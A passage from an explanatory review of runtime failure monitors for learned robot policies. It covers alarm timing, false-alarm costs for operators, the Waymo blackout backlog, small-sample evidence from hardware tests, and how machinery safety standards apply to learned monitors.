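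The alarms came on average 93% of the way to the deadline. Shangguan and colleagues consider a high percentage good because a robot that stops too early wastes time. But if the deadline falls 0.7 seconds into a run, 93% leaves only 0.05 seconds, or one and a half camera frames. The monitor has to find the outlines of the box and tray and compute the risk within that time, so a slightly slower computer could make timely alarms late.

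### Choosing a response in time

Stopping is usually the right response for a fixed arm with an empty gripper, but it can cause harm when the robot is carrying something. If the home robot is carrying a mug at half a metre per second and stops within 0.1 seconds, the coffee's surface tilts by about 27°, well past the 14° at which it spills. Stopping over 0.3 seconds tilts it by about 10°, though sloshing can add to that. A safe stop with hot liquid takes longer than an emergency stop, so the alarm has to come earlier.

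Stopping does not always end the danger either. An arm that freezes while holding a hot pan above somebody's lap is still dangerous, and it would be safer for the robot to put the pan down on a clear surface. If that takes three seconds, the monitor has to predict the trouble at least three seconds ahead. A two-legged robot falls if it cuts power in mid-stride, so it has to keep balancing until it has stopped. A later section discusses certified stops for humanoids.

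*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes an ordered list of fallbacks for a robot that has no acceptable action left. The robot first tries a pre-verified braking manoeuvre, then a short reverse movement to the last state with acceptable options, then a wider search for a plan, and finally a call to a human operator. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot falls back as well as how often it collides, because a robot that stops constantly is safe but useless. However, designers verify the braking manoeuvre only for states within the operating envelope. A robot that has left its validated conditions may also have left that envelope, so the guarantee may not hold.

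The best fallback depends on what is going wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor predicts the likely kind of failure, so that the robot can stop, retry or hand over accordingly. They suggest preparing for the riskiest of its top three predictions. This caution seems wise, because on the real robot its top prediction on an unseen task was only 8% more accurate than always choosing the most common failure. In a demonstration, the monitor paused the policy before a gripper missed a toy mushroom, and correcting the arm's position led to a successful grasp. The researchers didn't evaluate how often such corrections work.

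*AEGIS* (2026) switches to a stronger policy mid-task when a probe of the first policy's internal signals gives a warning. The robot does not have to stop, and the first policy, which needs less compute, can handle most of the task. Because accurate prediction does not guarantee effective prevention, *AEGIS* also measures how many runs the switch rescues. However, the stronger policy may be just as far outside its validated conditions, and switching policies does not fix a slippery gripper.

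A robot can also gain time by slowing down. In the pinch example, the arm closes the 10 cm gap in 0.4 seconds at 25 cm per second but takes a full second at 10 cm per second, which is enough for the 0.64-second chain described earlier. Shangguan and colleagues reduce the arm's speed in proportion to the risk, down to a minimum at the deadline. In one run planned to take 1.2 seconds, the object would have fallen after 0.86 seconds. With its speed adjusted, the arm finished safely in 1.3 seconds, while moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8. A false alarm then delays the robot by a fraction of a second, so the maker can set a sensitive threshold.

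*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to slow language models. The robot scores each observation for anomalies within one time step. If the score flags something odd, a language model reasons about whether to intervene, and the robot's planner allows for the time this takes. Until the answer arrives, the home robot would need to stay within reach of a clear surface where it could put down the hot pan. If the answer took 14 seconds, as GPT-4o's did in Agia's experiments, the robot might have to wait beside the worktop.

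### Reporting seconds against a stated hazard

A maker could test whether a monitor is fast enough for a specific hazard. For scalds, the robot could carry coloured water past a dummy while researchers induce slips, tilts and pushes. The researchers would replay recorded movements, as Shangguan and colleagues did with the tray, to find the latest moment at which the chosen response could still prevent harm. The monitor would then run live on the robot's own computer and trigger the response. The main result would be the share of failures in which the robot reached a safe state before the deadline, with late alarms and missed failures counted as unsuccessful. The researchers would also report the longest delay and the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

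The tray experiment covers most of this for one hazard, a falling object. No published study appears to have measured how late an alarm can come and still stop a learned robot from pinching a hand, spilling a hot drink or falling over.

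## How many false alarms and help requests can operators afford?

Lowering a monitor's threshold gives earlier alarms, but the robot then stops more often when nothing is wrong. Some researchers, including Römer and colleagues, would accept this where a failure could hurt someone, since a missed failure can cause a scald and a needless stop only wastes a minute. The opposing view is that people will switch off, ignore or refuse to buy a robot that keeps stopping, so its monitor won't prevent any harm.

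### A day of alarms

Suppose a robot does 200 tasks a day and fails at four of them. At FIPER's average rates of 92% detection and 35% false alarms, the robot raises about four real alarms and 69 false ones a day, so about one alarm in 20 is genuine. The table shows the effect of lower false alarm rates for a fleet of 50 such robots, if an operator needs two minutes for each alarm:

| False alarm rate | Alarms per robot per day | Share that are genuine | Operator time for 50 robots |
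|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 72 | 5% | 7,230 minutes (15 people on eight-hour shifts) |
| 5% | 13 | 27% | 1,350 minutes (3 people) |
| 0.5% | 5 | 79% | 470 minutes (1 person) |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes the detection rate stays at 92%, but raising the threshold on the same score would miss more failures. Its 0.5% limit is also hard to calibrate, because the conformal rule requires at least 199 successful runs and most of the experiments described so far had far fewer.

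Results from physical robots fall between the first two rows. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each run strayed from the closest human demonstration. When an arm hung a mug on a holder, the detector caught 78% of failures and flagged 18% of successes. When it poured marbles into a bowl, the figures were 98% and 9%. In the 200-task example, that comes to about 37 alarms a day for the mug task and 21 for the marble task. Per time step, the same detector was wrong only 3.2% and 0.7% of the time, but a run contains many steps and one false alarm is enough to call a person.

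Whether an operator should check an alarm that has a 5% chance of being genuine depends on the harm a failure would do. If c is the burden of a check and H is the harm avoided by catching a failure, measured in the same units, then checking is worthwhile when 0.05 × H is greater than c, so the harm must be more than 20 times the burden. A spilled kettle easily meets that threshold, but a dropped towel probably doesn't. This supports accepting frequent false alarms for dangerous tasks, provided that the operator checks the twentieth alarm as carefully as the first.

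### Whether people keep answering

Hospital researchers have studied this problem with patient monitors. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days and counted about 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They checked about 12,700 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found 89% of them false. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly after receiving more needless alarms in the previous two hours. Busy periods may bring both more alarms and slower responses, so the study does not prove that the alarms caused the delay. Still, the heart monitors in the 2014 study had about twice the share of genuine alarms that FIPER would have on the home robot.

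A small experiment in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gave a similar result. Ten people supervised three simulated robots that threaded rings onto a peg. Between requests for help, they played a memory game that stood in for their own work. The system that interrupted most made 22 requests per session, and participants found 18 matching pairs while the robots completed three tasks. ThriftyDAgger made eight requests, and participants found 33 pairs while the robots completed nine tasks. When participants watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in, the robots completed five. The systems also differed in when they asked for help, so the number of interruptions cannot explain the whole gap.

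### A budget for help

ThriftyDAgger sets the robot's thresholds for requesting help according to how much help people can give. The operator chooses a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot may request a handover. At every step, the robot computes two scores. Novelty is the disagreement among an ensemble of policies, and risk is one minus a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will finish the task from its current state. The threshold for each score is the 1 − α quantile of its values in past states. With α = 1%, the robot requests help when either score is higher than 99% of its past values.

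The rule for handing control back to the robot is stricter. The person keeps control until the risk falls below its past median and the robot's proposed action is close to the person's. This prevents control from passing back and forth every second.

In simulation, the robot switched to human control for novelty at 1.15% of steps and for risk at 0.79%. Each rate is near the 1% budget, but together they are nearly twice that. Even a small budget per step can lead to many requests per day. A run took about 106 steps, and the finished policy requested help 1.35 times per run, which would be 270 requests a day for a robot doing 200 tasks a day. On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, the policy succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with help. It made 0.4 requests per run, which would be 80 a day at the same workload.

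The budget sets how often the robot asks for help, regardless of how many steps are dangerous. If 5% of steps are dangerous, a budget of 1% leaves the robot without help on most of them. In an unfamiliar home, more scores exceed the old thresholds and the requests go over budget. Raising the thresholds brings the requests back within budget but makes the monitor less sensitive, as adaptive thresholds do. KnowNo instead lets the number of requests vary. When conditions get worse, either the error rate or the number of requests has to rise.

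### Sharing a few operators among many robots

When several robots need help at once, *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) ranks them by urgency and sends free operators to the most urgent ones. The best ranking put robots that were already stuck first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. In simulation, with 100 robots and ten trained policies acting as supervisors, it completed more tasks than the alternatives. With four physical arms pushing blocks and two people helping, its lead was small. The researchers suspect this is because people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which makes the policy look uncertain when it needs no help.

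Yu and colleagues used a simple queue for three physical arms that folded towels. When a robot's detector raised an alarm, the robot joined the queue and the first idle operator took it over. The robot then moved back to an earlier position while a person restored the scene. Across their tasks, retraining on the corrections cut the share of human intervention by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for a method that needs constant supervision. A remote operator could not do the whole job, because someone still has to be in the room to pick up a fallen mug. Some larger projects still rely on people watching. In one training method from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, an operator monitors execution and decides when to take over.

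Robots that share an operator may also have to wait for help. In the last row of the fleet table, alarms spread over a ten-hour day would keep one operator busy 78% of the time. If the alarms arrived independently at random and took varying amounts of time to handle, the average wait would be about seven minutes by standard queueing formulas. A second operator would cut it to about 20 seconds. *Fleet-DAgger* assumes that robots are independent and that operators switch between them instantly, and a real fleet may satisfy neither assumption.

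### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's first account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

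Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the state regulator, and the city's transport agency answered two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | A Waymo car blocks traffic near the burning substation, and firefighters have to move it |
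| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

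Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so up to 64 required someone to retrieve the car. Waymo notes that congestion and other drivers also caused stops, so the total overstates the effect of dark traffic signals. The city counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and considers the 42 an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency.

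The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. They spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, on a day when emergency calls were about 40% above average. The power cut therefore overloaded both the dispatchers and Waymo's hotline staff.

Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests. Early commentators suspected instead that the cars had lost their mobile connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* repeated that explanation. Waymo told the hearing that about 70 remote workers were on duty for its whole fleet at any time. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once and each answer had taken a minute, 70 people would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them all, even with no requests from other cities.

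Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in dark-signal requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they send fewer requests. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small. The blackout setting should shorten the queue, but it changes how every car in the region behaves. If the cars misjudge some kind of dark junction, many could now make the same mistake without a person checking.

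Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles, wanted companies to prove their cars could handle an earthquake. Both favoured extra permits for fleets above a certain size. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that poor sorting of requests could make delays grow faster than the staff shortage alone would explain. He also pointed out that some cars were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, argued that less human involvement would have been safer.

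Riggs's point about the confirmation checks is reasonable, since the cars evidently handled most of the 7,000 dark signals they crossed. It is unclear from the evidence how many of the remaining requests were unnecessary. The requests were harmful because a car could be left standing in a junction while it waited for an answer. A late answer would do much less harm if the check let the car pull over first.

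### Requests that arrive together

Waymo had designed for a single dark traffic signal, but its help system could not handle hundreds of cars meeting dark signals within the same few hours. Changes in conditions often affect many robots together, so the average request rate is a poor guide to the rate in the worst hour.

Suppose the 50 home robots share two operators, and a power cut leaves 25 of the robots in dim rooms. Each of those 25 asks for help once. At two minutes per request, the last robot waits 24 minutes. The 25 requests add only about a tenth to the day's normal total of 233, so they would barely change a monthly average. Software updates could cause similar surges, and so could Christmas trees, which appear in thousands of living rooms in the same few weeks.

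One operator can handle many help requests together when they share a cause. If 25 robots report poor light within a minute, the operator can look up the power cut and send them all the same instruction. Waymo's blackout setting does roughly this, but the approach works only for causes that someone has recognised. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 a line of Waymo cars stopped behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked the state later that month for standards covering driverless cars in major events and emergencies.

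The safest preparation for a home robot is a fallback that needs no operator, such as putting down what it is carrying, because the robot can then wait 24 minutes for an operator to answer.

### The figures that operators keep private

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for some 3,000 cars in early 2026, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars request help, and none of the seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stalled in the power cut, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. It released the total three weeks later but still claims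 confidentiality for its regular reports. *Fleet-DAgger* names Amazon, Nimble and Plus One among the companies whose warehouse robots call remote helpers, but gives no rates for these calls.

Fleet operators could settle much of the dispute by publishing monthly figures for tasks, alarms, interventions, the share of alarms that were genuine, and failures that no alarm preceded. They would also need to report the longest waits and the busiest hour. To find out whether an intervention was worth making, they could replay the same situation with and without human help, as researchers did for 40 robot navigation situations in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026).

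Testing the claim that people ignore a robot that stops too often requires a further comparison. An operator could run the same robots at several sites with different alarm thresholds, and record how quickly staff respond and how often they disable the monitor. If response times stay the same as false alarms rise, those who favor caution are right to accept more false alarms, and the cost is mainly wages. If response times lengthen, a lower threshold could leave more failures unaddressed even though the monitor detects more of them.

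## How reliable have monitors proven on real robots?

Published tests of monitors on physical robots are small. In the seven studies below, results range from barely better than chance to every failure caught, and much of that range comes from differences in test methods.

| Study | Robot | Tasks | Failures | How the failures came about | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two-armed Franka | 2 | About 60, with 2 to 30 per setting | The policy failed, mostly after people pulled, crumpled or swapped a towel | Balanced accuracy of 74% for the best score in each setting |
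| *SAFE* | Franka arm | 13 | 390 (30 per task) | The policy failed by itself | Area under the ROC curve of 0.87 on tasks from training, 0.64 on new ones |
| Römer and colleagues | Rope-folding robot, mobile robot | 2 | Part of 40 test runs | The policy failed, partly after changes to the rope or the chair's position | All failures caught, with false alarm rates of 30% and 7% |
| Munn and colleagues | Unitree G1 humanoid | 4 | 24 disturbed runs | Staged pushes, soft ground, loads, shoes and obstacles | 18 of 24 detected |
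| Huang and colleagues | Surgical research robot | 2 | 10 of each kind per task | Mostly induced | 95.6% detected, including two simulated tasks |
| Ward and colleagues | Two-armed robot steered by a person | Cable handling | 9 | Mostly dropped cables | 95% detected, with a false alarm rate of 12% |
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | Franka arm with a robotic hand | 2 | 25 (11 and 14) | The policy failed by itself | Area under the ROC curve of 0.84 and 0.70 at best |

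The results in the last column can't be used to rank the monitors, because the studies use different measures and different kinds of failure. The summary by Munn and colleagues mentions 16 real failures, but they used those runs to test the diagnosis of causes. Römer and colleagues used chair recordings from Agia and colleagues, who also caught every failure on that task, so the two perfect results are not independent evidence.

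### What a few dozen failures can show

Suppose a monitor catches all n failures in a test. The highest miss rate r that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − r)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all 50 failures in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a home robot that fails four times a day would have an undetected failure about every four days. With the ten chair failures, the upper limit is 26%. To show a miss rate below 1%, a maker needs 299 failures without a miss.

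Tests with some misses leave a wide range of possible detection rates too. The humanoid's monitor detected 18 out of 24, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 53% to 90%. The best monitor in the sparse-feature study caught eight of 11 failures on one task, so its true rate could be anywhere from 39% to 94%. It also raised one false alarm in eight successful runs, so its false alarm rate could be below 1% or as high as 53%.

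These ranges assume that the failures are independent, but in small trials they rarely are. All 11 failures on that task involved a pot lid, and all 14 on the other came from a single arrangement of cups. The trials therefore show how the monitor handles a few kinds of failure and provide little evidence about others.

### From simulation to the robot

Some monitors do as well on hardware as in simulation, or better. The humanoid's monitor did about as well on the robot as in simulation, and Römer and colleagues' monitor had a balanced accuracy of about 91% on its two real tasks, compared with 70% on the simulated ones. *SAFE* did slightly better on the real arm for tasks from its training, but much worse for new ones. The clearest drops occurred on *SAFE*'s new tasks and in the sparse-feature study, where the policy failed without anyone disturbing it. Deliberate disturbances may therefore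 make hardware tests easier, but there are too few studies to settle that.

The sparse-feature study shows the drop in most detail. Its monitor, MIND, reads a VLA's internal signals through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each list of signals into a much longer list of mostly zeros, in the hope that each entry tracks a single quantity. The researchers gave an entry a name, such as "the gripper closes next", if that fact was true at least 90% of the times the entry was active, and kept the name only if it also held on new runs. MIND then combines the recent activity of the named entries into a linear score, so an engineer can see which entries caused an alarm.

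The researchers also tested whether the policy uses these entries. With OpenVLA in simulation, they forced one entry at a time to a high value. For 12 of 14 named motions, the arm then moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before the change. With π<sub>0.5</sub>, forcing the entry named for one direction made the arm move that way less often. An entry's name can therefore describe what a policy is about to do even if forcing that entry isn't a reliable way to control the policy.

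On a real robot, a MIND monitor scored an area under the ROC curve of 0.70 when the robot put a pot and then its lid on a stove, and 0.60 when it stacked cups. Both uncertainty intervals included 0.5, which is chance. A monitor that read all the internal signals without naming them did about as well, at 0.74 and 0.61. In simulation, MIND scored 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92 on three suites of tasks, and 0.99 on four tasks with π<sub>0.5</sub>. It scored only 0.58 and 0.72 on two other simulated tasks because the researchers gave it only the opening frames.

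The 0.84 came from the best of several variants that the researchers had specified before training, with an interval of 0.64 to 1.00. A different variant was best on the cups, at 0.70. With so few runs, the measured area for a monitor whose true value is 0.70 would typically be off by about 0.12 in either direction, so the best of several similar variants could reach 0.84 largely by luck. Simulation was also a poor guide to which variant to choose. The variant that scored highest on two of the simulated suites, at 0.93 and 0.97, scored 0.68 on the stove task and 0.43 on the cups.

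A language model turned the active entries into a short note about what had gone wrong, but these notes were less reliable than the alarms. The model named the right kind of failure for 15 of 48 simulated failures with OpenVLA, three of eight failures on the stove task, and four of ten on the cups. It also described at least six of the eight successful cup runs as abnormal.

### Why real recordings contain so little failure

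The researchers attribute much of the gap to the person supervising the robot. When an attempt went wrong, the operator stopped the arm about two seconds later, which cut off the part of the run from which the monitor could learn most. As a result, only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed run showed the failure, compared with 64% to 66% in simulation, where nothing can break and failed runs continued to the time limit.

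To test whether the small number of runs was to blame instead, they cut the simulated data to the same numbers of failures and successes as on the robot. The median area stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. Training the robot's monitors on 6, 10 or 14 attempts also made no consistent difference. These results are good evidence that more short recordings would not help much, but weaker evidence that the missing footage is the cause, because the reduced simulation test kept the entries and names from the full data, and the simulator differs from a real robot in other ways. A more direct test would be to cut the simulated failures off after two seconds and see whether the scores fall to the robot's level.

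On the cup task, the best variant detected all six failures involving the second cup but missed all four involving the first, because those runs were stopped before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise. On the stove task, the variant's alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, roughly when the failure began.

### Judging finished recordings

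Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, gave thirteen vision-language models the instruction and recording of a finished attempt and asked whether it had succeeded. This is easier than monitoring a running robot, which requires a decision from part of an attempt. The benchmark contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real, and uses each source's outcome labels.

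The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. Other researchers had trained five of the thirteen models specifically to detect robot failures. These five scored between 50% and 63%, and each did worse than the general model it was built from, though two of the differences were under half a percentage point.

The models did well when success could be judged by which object had moved, and badly when it depended on whether two things were touching. On assembly tasks with small parts, none scored above 60%. Navasardyan and colleagues also read one model's reasoning, Gemma's, on a selection of its errors. Gemma tended to answer "success" when the images were unclear. In one video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma wrote that the apple was visible inside the bowl. In another, grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras showed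 them still on the table, and Gemma relied on the first. The researchers treat these as observations because they had no fixed protocol for reading the errors.

More reasoning did not seem to help, because Gemma's wrong judgements came with longer reasoning than its correct ones. Cropping the image to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's score from 77.3% to 79.7%. It corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong. Combining the three best models by majority vote gained about two points.

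The benchmark covers only arms with simple grippers working on tables, and it does not test monitors that read a policy's internal signals. It is still relevant to monitors that ask a vision-language model about a robot's progress, such as Agia and colleagues', because they have to solve the same visual problem with less of the recording.

### Design choices that raise the scores

**Staged failures.** The surgical monitor missed a much larger share of the policy's own failures than of those the researchers induced. In *FailBench*, Gemini and Gemma also did worse on natural failures. Averaged by source, Gemini's balanced accuracy is about 81% on the four real sources with staged or edited failures and 73% on the six with natural ones. Gemma's figures are 81% and 71%. Part of this gap comes from the assembly tasks in the natural group. Without them, the natural figures rise to 75% for Gemini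 and 73% for Gemma.

**Tuning on the test data.** *SAFE* chose each detector's settings by its results on held-out runs of the training tasks, then reported results on those same runs. Its 0.87 is therefore probably too high, but its 0.64 on new tasks is not affected in this way. Several earlier studies chose the best score or time window after seeing the results, which has the same effect.

Runs from one laboratory share a camera position, lighting, objects and a definition of failure. *FailBench* gives a rough measure of how much this matters. Guardian, a specialised model, did better than the general model it started from on the two data sources its makers had published, but on the other 11 it scored 60% against the general model's 64%. Testing on the same day as training also keeps the motors, light and people the same.

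As in LIBERO, a detector that only counts time can look good if failed runs continue after successful ones have ended. The sparse-feature study tested a rule that raised an alarm once an attempt had outlasted 95% of successful ones. The alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for MIND, so the rule is a useful minimum for any monitor to beat. *SAFE* avoided the problem on the real robot by ending all attempts at a task after the same number of steps. In one of *FailBench*'s sources, 61 of the 67 failures were timeouts, so the length of the recording may have been enough to identify some of them.

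Accuracy can be misleading when a test set has uneven numbers of failures and successes. A model called RoboFAC had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of attempts were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored about the same. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, RoboFAC labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

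A detector can also appear to predict failure by recognising which tasks or starting positions are difficult. With one simulated VLA, *SAFE* predicted 40% of failures after the first step, before the robot had done much. It may have detected a real problem, such as an object lying in an awkward place. But if one task failed far more often than the others, it could have predicted those failures just by identifying the task. The real-robot test had equal numbers of failures and successes for every task, so a detector could not predict failure from the task alone.

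### Tests by other groups

A monitor's results are more convincing when people who did not develop it reproduce them. Among the hardware studies, the closest case is *SAFE*'s test of logpZO, the score that did best for Xu and colleagues. On the Franka arm, logpZO did little better than chance on new tasks. Two researchers worked on both papers, so this was not an independent replication. The method also differed, using the VLA's internal features and a second model trained on failures.

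Researchers have compared several later monitors with *SAFE*. On new tasks with physical robots, *SAFE* did well in Park and colleagues' tests but barely better than chance in Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, probably in large part because the tasks differed. Both groups were also presenting monitors of their own, so they had less reason to spend time making *SAFE* work well. A comparison by a group with no monitor to promote would be fairer.

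The hardware results in the table come from separate attempts, most lasting no more than a few minutes, rather than from weeks of ordinary service. *AutoEval*'s run lasted 24 hours, but it measured how well policies performed and did not test a monitor. Short tests provide little evidence of how often a monitor raises alarms as a household rearranges its furniture, or whether people still respond to them after weeks of use.

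### What a sound trial looks like

The developers would fix the monitor's score, threshold and response, then hand the monitor to a team that had not built it, to run at several sites and on different days. Such cooperation is possible. Navasardyan and colleagues note that a project called RoboArena compared seven policies over 600 attempts at seven institutions, without telling the evaluators which policy they were judging.

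The robot would do its ordinary tasks and fail naturally, and the team would report any staged failures separately. Where nothing can break or hurt anyone, failing runs would continue to a fixed time limit. The operator would press a button when they would normally have stepped in, which preserves the footage and gives a time against which to measure the alarms. The monitor would be worth installing only if it beat two simple rules run alongside it, one that raises an alarm after a fixed time and one that always raises an alarm.

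People who have not seen the alarms should label the outcomes. *FailBench* shows why a vision-language model should not do it alone. For the home robot that does 200 tasks a day and fails at four, a model that judged 77% of failures and 77% of successes correctly would label about 48 attempts as failures, of which only three would be real. Measured against those labels, a perfect monitor that flagged only the four real failures would seem to miss more than 90% of failures.

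The test must run long enough to produce the required number of failures. If a monitor misses at most one of 46 failures, the team can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of failures. The home robot would take about 12 days to fail that often. To show a detection rate of at least 99%, the monitor would have to detect all of 299 failures, which would take the robot about 75 days to produce. Ten robots in ten homes would need about eight days, and the team could also see whether the monitor works better in some homes than in others. The false alarm rate takes less time to measure because successes are much more common. The single robot would complete 598 successful attempts in just over three days. If the monitor raised no false alarms during those attempts, the team could be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, at least for the conditions of those three days.

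## Can a learned monitor count as a safety function?

Even if a monitor did well in a long trial on ordinary tasks, its maker would still have to decide whether to rely on it to prevent injuries, such as a child being scalded by boiling water. Machinery standards define a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury, and the maker has to show how reliable it is. The maker doesn't have to show this for a monitor that only prevents broken plates and wasted time.

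One view among safety engineers is that certified, conventional devices must prevent injury, and that learned monitors should serve only uptime and quality. A force limit or a laser scanner works regardless of why the robot moved. If a home robot misjudges a dark kitchen and swings its arm towards its owner, the scanner in its base still detects her legs, and the arm still stops when it presses too hard. Neither device relies on training data, so a change such as a new curtain doesn't affect how it works. The learned policy itself is a poor safeguard. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, rated 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 industrial criteria, and even the best met only a fraction of them. They used a language model to help with the rating and compared its judgements with those of experts.

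The opposing view is that conventional devices cannot detect some hazards at all. A force sensor gives the same reading for a kettle of cold water and a kettle of boiling water, and it can give the same reading for a bottle of juice and a bottle of drain cleaner. A scanner that stops the arm whenever somebody is near would also stop the robot from handing anyone a drink. If only a trained network can recognise these hazards, someone has to establish how far to trust it.

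Conventional devices can handle part of this. A temperature sensor in the gripper would detect the boiling water without any learning, and the maker could program the robot not to open the cupboard where the drain cleaner is kept. But the cupboard rule fails when somebody leaves the bottle on the table, and no cheap sensor distinguishes drain cleaner from juice.

Both sides would install the learned monitor, but they disagree about whether to give it credit, meaning whether the maker may allow a task that would be too dangerous without it. If the monitor gets no credit, the home robot may carry hot drinks only if doing so would be safe enough with the monitor switched off.

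### What the standards require

Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, a maker lists a machine's hazards and estimates how severe and how likely each harm is. The maker then reduces the risk in a fixed order, first by designing the hazard out, then by adding guards and protective devices, and finally by warning the user. For the kettle, designing the hazard out might mean a lid that locks or a robot that never handles boiling water. A function that makes the robot put the kettle down when a child approaches is a protective device. The last step would be a warning in the manual, which would not help a three-year-old.

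A protective function that depends on a control system needs a performance level under ISO 13849-1. The standard's risk graph sets the required level from the severity of the injury, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. A scald from a full kettle is serious and a small child can hardly avoid it, so the graph gives level d even if children are rarely nearby. Each level corresponds to a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour:

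| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Less than one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10,000 hours (about 1 year) |
| b | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| c | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 333,000 hours (38 years) |
| d | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| e | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

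Engineers calculate this figure from the parts' failure data, the share of dangerous faults the system detects in itself, the number of redundant channels, and how well those channels resist failures from a common cause.

The maker also has to define a safe state, which the function must reach and hold. For a robot holding a full kettle, this might be "the kettle stands upright on a stable surface", so the function would have to set the kettle down safely as well as detect the child.

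### Why a miss rate is not a failure rate

Römer and colleagues' monitor caught 92% of failures on average. If the home robot left its validated conditions once a day and a monitor missed 8% of those exits, it would miss one about every 12 days, or 300 hours. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the monitor appears to fail more than 3,000 times too often.

This comparison mixes two kinds of quantity. The performance level mainly describes how often equipment breaks in a way that disables the function. For example, if a light curtain's output sticks at "clear", the curtain detects nobody until someone repairs it. The 8% is a probability per exit for a monitor with nothing broken. The network works as trained but gives the wrong answer. Engineers call this a systematic failure because it comes from the design, and replacing parts does not fix it. The standards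 mostly control such failures through specification, review and testing, and do not assign them an hourly rate.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, uses a probability of failure per demand for functions needed no more than once a year. Its lowest integrity level allows failure on up to 10% of demands. The 8% is within that limit, but the limit doesn't apply to a function needed once a day. The calculation also mainly covers hardware faults.

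An argument can join the two figures by converting both into the rate of hazardous events that nothing stops. For the learned monitor, this rate is

r = D × h × m × b + f

where D is the number of domain exits per hour, h the share of them that would injure someone if nothing intervened, m the share of those dangerous exits that the monitor misses, b the share of the misses that other protective measures also fail to stop, and f the rate at which hardware faults lead to such events.

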